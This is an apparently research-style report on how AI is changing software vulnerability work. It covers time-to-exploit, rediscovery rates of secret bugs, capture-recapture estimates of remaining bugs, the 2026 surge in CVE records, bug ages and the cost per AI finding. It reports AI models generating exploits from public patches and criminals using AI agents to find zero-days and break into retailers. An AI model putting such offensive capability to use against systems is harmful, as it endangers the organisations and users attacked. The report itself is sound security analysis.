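In one of Google's examples, an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human direction. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Time-to-exploit depends only on the first of these six groups. If AI mainly helps later groups catch up, victims could suffer many more attacks without any change in the measure.

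Google also found that 50% of the vulnerabilities it judged likely to be AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Such flaws are especially useful to attackers. According to Mascellino, Google thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers point their AI agents, and it considers exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

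### Exploits built from public patches

Lbath and colleagues summarise two demonstrations from 2026 that tested how quickly AI could turn public patches into exploits. In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours. A browser engine runs a website's code, usually inside the browser's sandbox, so an attacker who controls the engine often needs further exploits to escape the sandbox. Ordinary criminals could not sign up for this model.

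In October, the research institute Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one anyone can download) released in August, developed attacks against six releases of Firefox. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. Epoch AI gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, so the model had no advantage over a real attacker at that time.

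A separate comparison by Anthropic suggests that GLM 5.3 and Mythos Preview are close in ability. On a set of browser-engine vulnerabilities, GLM 5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. An attacker can rerun a model until it succeeds, so a low success rate matters less than it would for a human expert who needs weeks per attempt.

These demonstrations show that attackers could now work within hours on at least some difficult targets, but not that they generally do. The CVE records in the KEV analysis show no sign of it, but they end in mid-July, and GLM 5.3 came out in August. The flat median is therefore almost no evidence of what attackers would do once they could download a model this strong.

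Attackers may also gain less from speed than the demonstrations suggest. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. They also cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. A criminal who needs a week to write an exploit can therefore still find many unpatched targets. AI would help that criminal more by making it possible to exploit many more bugs, including obscure ones that were not worth a week of skilled work. Google's counts would then rise before any source's median time to exploit fell.

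There is now some evidence that people outside research laboratories are trying this. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits. The November discovery fits Google's earlier suspicion about n-days, but it does not show how many attacks came from the tool.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

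In May 2026 Google described a criminal group that had used an AI model to find a zero-day and build an exploit for it. According to The Next Web, the flaw was a logic error that traditional scanners had missed, and the group had a record of mass exploitation. Google worked with the vendor to deal with the flaw, and does not believe the group used its Gemini model.

The Next Web writes that Google's discovery prevented the planned mass attack, while the Fortune report reproduced in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* says only that it may have done so. The case shows that at least one criminal group had the skill and motive to use AI to find vulnerabilities by May, but one case is not enough to support The Next Web's conclusion that criminals are doing so at scale. If Google did stop the attack in time, the flaw would have no date of first exploitation, so time-to-exploit figures would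 not include it.

Lbath and colleagues list other incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run with the help of AI, and in September 2026 the company Gambit Security described AI agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers at $25 a target. Lbath and colleagues add that no source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, similarly judged that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of the year but mostly added to established methods.

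Reports from autumn 2026 are more worrying. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

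The change appears much larger in Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate was more than seven times as high. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate them from the rest. A single breach at a shared supplier could also lead many of its customers to file reports.

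Neither report measures time-to-exploit. Attackers can also get in with a stolen password or through a bug that has been public for years, and only 32% of intrusions in Mandiant's investigations for 2025 began with an exploit. The NCSC's remark about good practice suggests that many of the autumn attacks relied on stolen passwords or old bugs. Attacks could therefore increase while the delay between disclosure and first exploitation stays the same.

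The KEV analysis by Lbath and colleagues could not have detected the autumn rise in any case. It requires 104 days of follow-up, so a CVE record from 1 September becomes usable in mid-December, and one from the end of November in mid-March 2027. Analysts could get an earlier answer by counting the vulnerabilities exploited within seven days of their CVE records and publishing each month's count a few weeks later. That count would rise if attackers became faster or if they exploited more new bugs. Investigators would also later add some attacks they had missed at first.

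## Are separate finders hitting the same bugs more often?

An attacker who exploits an undisclosed bug depends on nobody else reporting it. If separate finders now hit the same bugs more often, secret exploits will stop working sooner.

Rediscovery also determines whether reporting a bug takes an exploit away from someone else. If a researcher reports 100 bugs, patching them takes five exploits from a hostile government that secretly holds five of those bugs, and 50 from one that holds 50. US agencies face the same question in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where they decide whether to disclose a bug or keep it for spying. Trey Herr, then at Harvard, told CyberScoop in 2017 that a high rediscovery rate was a reason for agencies to keep fewer bugs. Lbath and colleagues note that the custom of giving vendors 90 days to fix a bug also rests on the assumption that nobody else is likely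 to find it in the meantime.

According to Ablon and Bogart, a low rediscovery rate may mean either that bugs are very plentiful or that they are very hard to find. If bugs are plentiful, an attacker who loses one to a patch can usually find another.

### How long a private stockpile lasted

The 207 exploits Ablon and Bogart studied came from a group of developers, some of whom had worked for governments. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to include. More than half of the bugs were still secret when the data ended in March 2016.

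Counting only the bugs that had already become public would make lifetimes look too short, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which doctors use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. A bug that is still secret after six years counts as having lasted at least six years. Among the 127 exploits in this analysis, a quarter became public within about 18 months and half within about five years. The average depends on when the remaining bugs would become public. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant risk of discovery, which gave an average secret lifetime of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

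The study's other well-known figure, a rediscovery rate of about 5.7% a year, comes from a separate calculation. Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of the stockpile that became public in each one-year period, then removed those exploits. The median yearly share was 5.76%. With 90-day periods the median was 0.87%, and with all 14 years as one period the share was 40%.

The average lifetime of 6.9 years does not fit the median yearly rate of 5.7%, which Lbath and colleagues and others quote as the yearly chance of rediscovery. At a constant risk, that lifetime implies that 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13%, of exploits become public each year. The median is lower partly because it gives no extra weight to years in which many exploits became public. The yearly shares also come from a larger sample that includes exploits of unknown status. The median is even less useful for 30-day periods, where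 it was zero because no exploit became public in most of them. For judging how long a secret will last, 13% is the better estimate from the same data.

Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that the sample is small and may be unusual. He adds that the study measures how often secret bugs become public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about rival governments finding the same bugs in secret. Ablon and Bogart could not get a rival's stockpile for comparison, so they used public finders as a stand-in and called that assumption weak.

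The figures also describe exploits, and an exploit can stop working when somebody finds just one of the bugs it uses. If a phone chain uses ten bugs and each has a 2% chance of discovery in a year, the chain has an 18% chance of losing at least one. Its owner may be able to restore the chain by replacing the lost bug.

### Duplicate reports in bug trackers

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured rediscovery from vendors' records. It used 2,679 reports of serious vulnerabilities in four projects and counted a bug as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

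| Project | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported by two or more parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–17 | 1,798 | 195 (10.8%) |
| Android | 2015–16 | 352 | 77 (21.9%) |
| Firefox | 2012–16 | 472 | 66 (14.0%) |
| OpenSSL | 2014–16 | 57 | 2 (3.5%) |
| Total | 2009–17 | 2,679 | 340 (12.7%) |

These are revised figures. The first version, from July 2017, relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. After criticism, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged that many of the duplicates came from Google's automated fuzzing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. The 60-day rediscovery rate for Chrome was 12.57% in the original abstract by Herr and colleagues, 6–9% in Herr and Schneier's provisional correction, and 10.8% in the final version. Herr and Schneier also withdrew a claim that rediscovery of bugs held by the US National Security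 Agency (NSA) might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

The revised count still treats Google's fuzzing system as a separate finder when an outsider reports the same bug. Herr and colleagues defend this by arguing that attackers can run fuzzers too. But the duplicate rate then partly measures how thoroughly a vendor tests its own code. Google now uses AI agents to test Chrome, so duplicates could rise for that reason alone.

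Trackers also miss real rediscoveries. In 2014 a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so Heartbleed is not one of the two duplicates in the table. Finders have little reason to report a bug once a patch is public, and criminals who find it before then do not report it.

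### Why the two rates differ

The studies differ more than the yearly figures suggest. Within a month of the first report, 6.9% of the Chrome bugs and 13.9% of the Android bugs had received a second report. It took about a year for others to find a comparable share of the bugs in the private stockpile.

Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. The stockpile contained bugs that skilled developers had chosen and turned into working exploits. A tracker contains bugs that somebody has already reported, so they tend to be where public researchers look. Less serious bugs also seem to have more duplicates. In data that the bounty platform Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the duplicate rate was 16.9% for bugs in the highest severity tier, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two.

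The definitions of a collision also differ. A tracker counts any second report before the fix, while Ablon and Bogart counted a collision only when the bug became public. Their count would miss a bug that another private group had found and kept secret.

Public finders are also not fully independent. When a well-known researcher publishes a flaw in an antivirus program, others start searching the same program. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate such cases from independent discoveries. This shared attention helps explain why so many duplicates arrive within weeks.

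Detecting an effect of AI therefore requires a series from one source with unchanged rules. Even then, a change of a few percentage points would be weak evidence. The yearly rates for Chrome, Firefox and Android, which start in 2010, ranged from 4.4% to 23.3% long before AI systems were reporting bugs in large numbers.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

Overlap between finders can also help estimate how many bugs nobody has found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches and marks 100 fish, releases them, and later catches 80. If eight of the 80 have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 1,000.

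For two bug finders, the formula is:

Total bugs ≈ (first finder's bugs × second finder's bugs) ÷ bugs in common

The estimate is very sensitive to the number in common. In this table, the first finder reports 100 bugs and the second reports 80.

| Bugs in common | Estimated total | Different bugs found so far | Apparently still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 178 | 3,822 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 172 | 828 |
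| 40 | 200 | 140 | 60 |

The formula assumes that one finder is no more or less likely to find a bug that the other has found. This assumption fails when both finders use the same AI model. They may share 40 bugs because the model finds the same kinds of mistake each time, even if the program contains 1,000 bugs. The formula then gives an estimate of 200, so the program seems to have far fewer bugs left than it does. If the finders look for different kinds of bug, the estimate is too high, because they share few findings even when few bugs remain.

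An experiment with AI agents shows how large these errors can be, although it covered all kinds of bugs, not just vulnerabilities. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave agents copies of 20 open-source projects as they stood in January 2025, and compared the agents' findings with the 2,457 bugs in those copies that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent found only 20.8% of those bugs. Most of its other findings were probably real too, since a panel of AI judges, which the researchers checked against a human, confirmed 84% of the agents' unmatched findings.

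One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, reported an average of 2,774 bugs at its medium setting and found 7.6% of the bugs the maintainers fixed. If about 90% of its findings were real, the formula gives a total of roughly 33,000 bugs. But within a given type of bug, Luna's runs typically overlapped 6.3 times more with each other than with the maintainers' fixes, so replacing those fixes with a second Luna run would cut the estimate to about 5,000.

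The lower figure is almost certainly wrong. Paina and colleagues project that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within ten years, and that count excludes the bugs they leave unfixed. The higher figure could also be wrong, because agents and maintainers tend to notice different things. For example, wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but only 10% of the maintainers' fixes.

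Correlation between finders is misleading only when estimating how many bugs remain. For the owner of a secret exploit, the bug stops being secret whether two finders reached it independently or with the same model.

### Do AI tools find the same bugs?

Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, expects AI to make independent discovery more likely and to shorten the useful life of secret bugs. Geenens, who works for the security company Radware, supports this with time-to-exploit figures, which do not measure how often two people find the same bug. d'Antoine's prediction of half-days rests on a similar expectation.

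Vlcek makes two claims that seem to conflict. In his argument about exploit prices, he assumes that users of the same public model find the same bugs. But he also reports that his company, AISLE, compared different analysis engines on identical code and found that their results "barely overlap". He gives no figures for the comparison.

Experiments by Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) suggest that the two claims are compatible. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, they ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on one real program whose flaws were not yet public, and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. Even the most productive combination found only 60.4% of the flaws over two runs, but two or more models found all but 14.3%.

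Any two models may still have shared only a minority of their findings. Suppose each of 24 independent finders has a 20% chance of finding any given bug. Two finders with 100 findings each would share only about 20, which a vendor might reasonably describe as little overlap. Yet the chance that at least two of the 24 find a given bug is about 97%. A secret exploit's lifetime depends on everyone who is searching, so AI could shorten it greatly even if the overlap between any two tools stays small.

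The experiment probably overstates how often different models find the same bugs, because every model used the same scanning program, which picked about 150 files for the model to examine. Competing products may choose different files and so find different bugs, even if they use the same model.

A single model does not always find the same bugs when it is run twice. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of bugs found in both by the number found in at least one. The overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the model. If each run found 100 bugs, the two would share about 52 at the low end and 91 at the high end. Two people using the same model could therefore get noticeably different lists, but one of them could find many of the other's bugs by running the model again.

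*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether cheaper models could find 95 real vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered. Four passes by the best model found 65 of them, while one pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68, only three more. Forty runs by ten models found 84 in total. The sample favours the models, because an AI had already found every bug in it. The result suggests that an attacker who finds a bug with a leading model and keeps it secret should not expect cheaper models to miss it for long.

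Recognising a bug is also much easier than finding it in a large program. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes an experiment that a researcher named Fort published within days of Claude Mythos Preview's announcement. Fort gave small and open-weight models the isolated functions containing bugs Mythos had found, and they often recognised the same flaws. In a related test, open-weight models running on one consumer graphics card found the target bug but also raised many false alarms. They did better when the testers added a check for whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code. Rediscovery by ordinary attackers may therefore depend more on this kind of filtering than on access to the strongest model.

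In Paina and colleagues' results, the agents' findings resembled one another far more than they resembled the bugs that maintainers fixed. If the same holds for security flaws, AI users will often find the same flaws as each other, but will less often find the ones in stockpiles that people built by hand. Exploits found with AI would then lose their secrecy faster than older ones found by hand.

### What would duplicate reports show?

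Bounty platforms and open-source projects could test for convergence by publishing the share of valid bugs that are reported more than once. A rise would not prove convergence, because the share also grows the longer bugs stay open. In Herr and colleagues' data, it rose from 6.9% after one month to 9.5% after three for Chrome, and from 13.9% to 20.2% for Android. If a surge in AI reports delays a vendor's fixes from one month to three, the share could rise by about 40% even if finders are no more likely to find the same bugs.

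A better measure would be the share of valid, serious bugs that a different party reports again within a fixed period of the first report, such as 14 days. It should exclude bugs that the vendor fixed before the period ended, because no duplicates would appear after the fix. It should also separately count duplicates involving the vendor's own AI, two outsiders with AI tools, or a human and an AI. The human–AI group would come closest to showing whether AI can find bugs that people are keeping secret.

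According to a Bugcrowd observation quoted by Sophos, skilled researchers there find one way around a customer's access controls and then use AI to look for the same weakness throughout its systems. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd says that bugs of this kind, which used to emerge from a programme over years, can now surface in hours or days. An attacker who already knew of such a bug would have less time to use it. This isn't evidence of faster rediscovery, though, because rediscovery means several researchers finding the same bug, and here one researcher is finding many related ones.

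Reports that arrive close to an attack are also hard to interpret. In 2022 a researcher using a pseudonym reported a zero-day in Sophos's firewall and received $20,000. Sophos later found that attackers had used the flaw before the report. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but the device's internet address was in China, and the attackers' choice of victims fitted Chinese state interests. Sophos suspects that somebody may have used the bug and then sold it to the company, but it can't prove a connection.

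In an earlier case in 2020, Sophos received a report of a flaw one day before a wave of attacks. The report came from a device in the Chinese city that Sophos later identified as the centre of the activity. The attacks used a different flaw, and Sophos has low confidence that the report and the attacks were directly connected. Shortly after Sophos published details of the attacks, the German company Code White reported a third firewall flaw. Its researchers were building an exploit for their own security tests.

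None of these is a clear case of two people independently finding the same bug, and all of them predate capable AI bug finders. If similar coincidences became common in 2026, the cause could be finders using the same AI models, but it could also be leaks, sellers who sell the same bug twice, or researchers following up on news of an attack.

### The overlap that outsiders cannot see

The most important overlap is between the bugs that governments and criminals keep secret and those that defenders find. Measuring it requires both lists. Vendors can count duplicates among the reports they receive, but they cannot know how many of those bugs were already in someone else's stockpile. A government can check its own stockpile against each new disclosure, and a broker can see when two researchers offer it the same bug, but neither has much reason to publish the result.

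Leaks occasionally provide evidence of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues examined five serious vulnerabilities in the NSA tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers, and found that one had already been discovered in an attack and patched. That is a rediscovery rate of 20%, but the sample is only five bugs, and nobody outside the agency knows how typical they were.

A registry of hashed bug descriptions could in principle measure the overlap without disclosing the bugs. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the text. Each participant would submit fingerprints of its bugs, and identical fingerprints from two participants would show that they had found the same bug.

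The first difficulty is that a slight change in wording produces a completely different fingerprint. Galea Curmi and Wilde needed a separate matching step because different models described the same flaw in different words. Paina and colleagues' automatic matcher was about 98% accurate, but it had to read the descriptions, which people keeping bugs secret want to prevent. Participants could agree on a fixed format, such as the file, the function and the type of flaw, but this would wrongly merge different bugs in the same function, which Ablon and Bogart call close collisions.

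A fixed format also makes the fingerprints easy to guess. A program with 100,000 functions and 50 types of flaw has only five million possible entries. An ordinary computer could calculate all their fingerprints in seconds, so anyone with a copy of the registry could see which functions contained secret bugs. Some cryptographic methods let two parties count the entries they share without showing each other their lists. These methods would prevent this attack, but a participant could still submit guesses to test what the other side holds, and the parties would have to trust each other to submit genuine bugs.

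More simply, a government could publish the share of its stockpile that became public each quarter, without describing any of the bugs or waiting years for complete lifetimes. If an agency held 200 exploits with the average lifetime that Ablon and Bogart found, about seven should become public in a typical quarter, or about 14 if AI doubled the risk of discovery. Chance would usually move these counts by two to four, so two or three quarters of data could reveal the doubling. An agency might still refuse, because its targets would also learn how quickly it was losing exploits.

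## Are more and older bugs coming to light?

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records published in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Easier bug-finding could explain this growth, but so could changes in who issues records and how.

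### What lies behind the rise

GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft account for about two thirds of the increase of roughly 50,000 records. A new policy at one or two of these issuers could move the worldwide total. But the other issuers together also published roughly 17,000 more records than a year earlier. Even if they had issued every record in 2025, that would be growth of about 40%, so their actual growth was higher.

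Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software, whereas from 2019 to 2025 the number had grown by at most 1.3 times a year. Third-party issuers, such as researchers and bounty programmes, issued only 1.6 times as many, although their numbers had been growing faster than vendors' since 2022. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. If so, the total number of records is better evidence of what defenders do with AI than of what attackers can do with it.

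Lbath and colleagues found only 268 records from 2025 that credit an AI system with the discovery. There were 2,290 from January to October 2026, but these made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of each quarter's total. The true share must be higher, since most records don't name a tool. Because the share stayed steady, AI-credited records grew only about as fast as the rest during 2026. The catalogue data are not enough to tell whether AI was also behind much of the rest, with a constant fraction of finders mentioning it, or whether something unrelated to AI increased both groups.

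About 43% of the 2026 records credit a finder, and they name 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Finders with no earlier credit since 2018 received 70% of the credits. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Experienced researchers using new pseudonyms would also count as newcomers, but AI tools that let inexperienced people find real bugs are a more likely explanation for the increase than a sudden rise in new pseudonyms. These newcomers may still be unable to turn a bug into a working exploit.

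Disclosed bugs also received higher severity ratings. The share rated high or critical (at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale) rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Part of this rise continues an older trend. With the mix of issuers held constant, the share rose four points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, and then eleven points to 57% in the latest period. Records that name an AI finder were about as severe as other records from the same issuers. Individual projects may see a different pattern. For example, curl's maintainer reports mostly low- and medium-severity findings.

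### Firefox, where the tool is known

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, has named the AI models it used to find bugs. Pesoli and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released in April 2026. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), 180 of those were high severity, meaning an attacker could exploit them if the user visited a malicious page.

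Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Excluding the 271 leaves 152, which is still seven times that average. Some of those may also be AI discoveries, since Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits "other AI models". The April total was five times March's, so Mozilla must have fixed about 85 in March, already four times the 2025 average.

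This is much stronger evidence than the worldwide count because the program, the vendor and the main tool are all known, but it does not isolate the model's effect. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* quotes Mozilla's explanation that the models had become far more capable and its engineers much better at steering them and filtering their output. A team using the same model with cruder supporting software would probably have found fewer bugs.

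Some of the bugs were very old. One of the examples Mozilla published had been in the code for 20 years, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

### How researchers estimate a bug's age

Programmers record each change to a program as a commit, and a command called "blame" shows which commit last altered each line. To estimate how long a bug has been in the code, researchers start from the fix and run the command on the lines that the fix deleted or changed. The commits it returns are candidates for the one that introduced the bug.

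The candidate commits often have different dates, so the estimate depends on how researchers combine them. One earlier method used the most recent date. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had traced by hand, and found that it underestimated the bugs' age by an average of 347 days. They preferred an average weighted by how many lines lead back to each commit. If three lines lead to a commit from 2015 and one leads to a commit from 2019, the estimate is 2016.

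That method overestimates the age of bugs by 117 days on average, and its errors for individual bugs have a standard deviation of about two and a half years. Across 100 bugs, most of the errors cancel, and the average age is usually accurate to within six months. The method can therefore show a trend in a large project but can't reliably date a particular bug.

Some bugs have no single date of introduction. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that, on average, at least four commits contribute to a vulnerability. One CVE record for Linux's Bluetooth drivers covers mistakes from five commits spread over eight years, and Alexopoulos and colleagues count its age from the earliest. Dating bugs by version number instead of by commit tends to overstate their age. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by GitHub, used version ranges and warned that its ages were probably too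 long, because a notice that a bug affects everything "at or before version X" also covers versions written before the bug existed.

### Are the bugs older than before?

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 11 open-source projects and found that the average vulnerability was about four years old when developers fixed it. The average was about two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL. The overall average rose by 43 days a year, largely because the code was getting older. A rise in 2026 could therefore point to AI only if it is faster than that.

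Lbath and colleagues measured a bug's age from the release that introduced it to its fix. From July to October 2026, severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of that increase came from growth in records of all kinds. For example, if the number of dated records quadruples and the share of old, severe bugs among them rises from 8% to 15%, there are 7.5 times as many such bugs, although their share has less than doubled.

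The share of old bugs, which is the better guide to whether finders are reaching older flaws, rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Ordinary ageing would not produce so large a rise. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that bug ages roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the share older than ten years is e^(−3,652/*a*) for an average age of *a* days. Their average of 1,501 days gives a share of 8.8%, and raising that average by 43 days would add about 0.6 points. The same calculation gives only about two points even for Linux, where the average rose by about 155 days a year.

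The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different software. Lbath and colleagues know the age of most Linux kernel bugs but only 2 to 3% of other bugs. The share of old bugs could also have risen because the kernel, or another project with very old code, contributed a larger share of the bugs with known ages. Still, the change is large enough that the bugs found in 2026 probably were older, at least in software whose history is available.

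### Fixing what people find

Vendors have not become noticeably slower at fixing bugs. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, the median time from report to release for fixed cases was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The Initiative gives vendors 120 days, and the median may stay steady even as their workload grows because some vendors work to that deadline. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but the data cover only six weeks of it and 28 fixed cases.

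No advisory in the sample credits an AI with finding a bug. Chrome's bug tracker does include reports that credit an AI, and Chrome fixed those bugs in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for external reports in 2026.

These medians exclude every report that nobody has fixed. Lbath and colleagues also collected the share of reports that led to a fix:

| Source of reports | Reports | Fixed | Share |
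|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into projects' own workflow, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, automated reports to Linux developers, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI bug-finding, according to the OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures. Anthropic's reports are also recent, so maintainers have had less time to deal with them. But its two rows contain about 4,500 unfixed reports. Some may be invalid, and most of the rest probably have no CVE record yet. The CVE catalogue is therefore behind what AI has already found, and the delay grows if models find bugs faster than maintainers can handle them.

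### Will the bugs run out?

Suppose a program contains a large stock of old bugs, and programmers keep adding new ones. A powerful new search method should raise the number of fixes and their average age until the old stock is gone, and then both should fall. This hypothetical example assumes that the old bugs average ten years:

| Year | Old bugs fixed | Recent bugs fixed | Average age of recent bugs | Average age of all bugs fixed |
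|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 40 | 60 | 2 years | 5.2 years |
| During the sweep | 400 | 100 | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| After the sweep | 10 | 90 | 1 year | 1.9 years |

The 2026 data look like the second row. The dispute is over whether the third row will ever arrive.

Researchers were already arguing about this twenty years ago. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), used a model in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of bugs left:

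Bugs found per year = *N* × *b* × e^(−*bt*)

Here *N* is the number of bugs at the start, *b* is the rate at which finders discover each one, and *t* is the time in years. With 1,000 bugs and *b* at 0.2, finders report about 200 a year at first and 74 a year after five years. Rescorla could not rule out a flat rate of reports, which would mean that the supply of bugs is effectively endless and that fixing them hardly improves the program.

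Ozment and Schechter (*Milk or Wine*, 2006) then studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They tracked the bugs already present in a 1998 release for seven and a half years. People reported 58 of these bugs in the first half of that period and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that the reported bugs made up 68% of those originally present. The decline was slow, since half of the reported bugs took more than two and a half years to surface. They also had no measure of how hard people were looking, so some of the decline could reflect lost interest.

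Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* and concluded that both programs had become less vulnerable. But in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD as well as the 271 in Firefox. The earlier decline may have been real, but it could only show that people were running out of bugs that their own methods could find. *N* in Rescorla's formula depends on the search method as well as the program, because a better method can find more bugs.

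Alexopoulos and colleagues expected modern fuzzers, which open-source projects widely adopted around 2016, to make the age of memory bugs surge and then fall considerably. They found neither change in Linux. Researchers who had fuzzed the kernel's USB drivers in 2017 did so again in 2019 and found more bugs, including some more than 13 years old. New fuzzing techniques kept exposing bugs that earlier ones had missed, and each new AI model could do the same.

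The security writer Bruce Schneier framed the question in 2014 as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Each fix noticeably reduces what attackers could find only if vulnerabilities are sparse. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as writing that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Lbath and colleagues cite other practitioners who expect the surge to end once somebody has searched through the existing code. They also cite Alex Gaynor and curl's Daniel Stenberg for the opposite view, that fixing bugs one at a time does not eventually make software secure.

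The monthly count was still rising in October, so the records show no sign yet that bugs are running out. This is weak evidence that bugs are plentiful, because a sparse supply would also produce a surge at first. It only counts against the idea that a few months of searching would use up the supply. Lbath and colleagues plot a scenario in which the surge peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months, but they take the date of the peak from practitioners' forecasts.

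A more direct test would be to run the same model on the same program, with the same budget, after the vendor has fixed every bug from the first search. If the second search finds few bugs, the vendor has removed most of what that model can find. The vendor could then try a stronger model. A few dozen more bugs would support Holley's optimism, while several hundred would mean that attackers with the stronger model still had many bugs to choose from.

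## What does it now cost an AI to find a bug?

A higher count of new bugs could come from better models or from bigger budgets. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model credits, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if companies had spent as much on searching with them. The cost per validated finding takes that spending into account. Exploit prices and bounties are supposed to reveal this cost, and anyone who runs a search can measure it directly.

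### Three costs for the same bug

An AI search first produces candidates, which are reports that a flaw may exist. Pesoli and colleagues add up what it costs to turn candidates into something useful. With simplified notation, generating them costs:

*G* = runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tools

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and "tools" covers expenses such as the computers that build and run the target program. The same bug then has three different costs:

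Cost per candidate = *G* / *N*

Cost per validated finding = (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *s*)

Cost per finding with proven impact = (*G* + *V* + *I*) / (*N* × *s* × *e*)

Here *N* is the number of candidates, *s* is the share of candidates that are real vulnerabilities, and *e* is the share of real vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. *V* is the cost of checking every candidate and *I* is the cost of testing whether the real ones are exploitable, and both consist mostly of wages.

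In this hypothetical example, two tools each produce 1,000 candidate bugs. An expert paid $150 an hour takes one hour to check each candidate and eight hours to test whether a real bug is exploitable.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per candidate | $2 | $20 |
| Share that are real | 10% | 90% |
| Cost per validated finding | $1,520 | $189 |
| Share of real bugs that are exploitable | 25% | 25% |
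| Cost per finding with proven impact | $10,880 | $5,556 |

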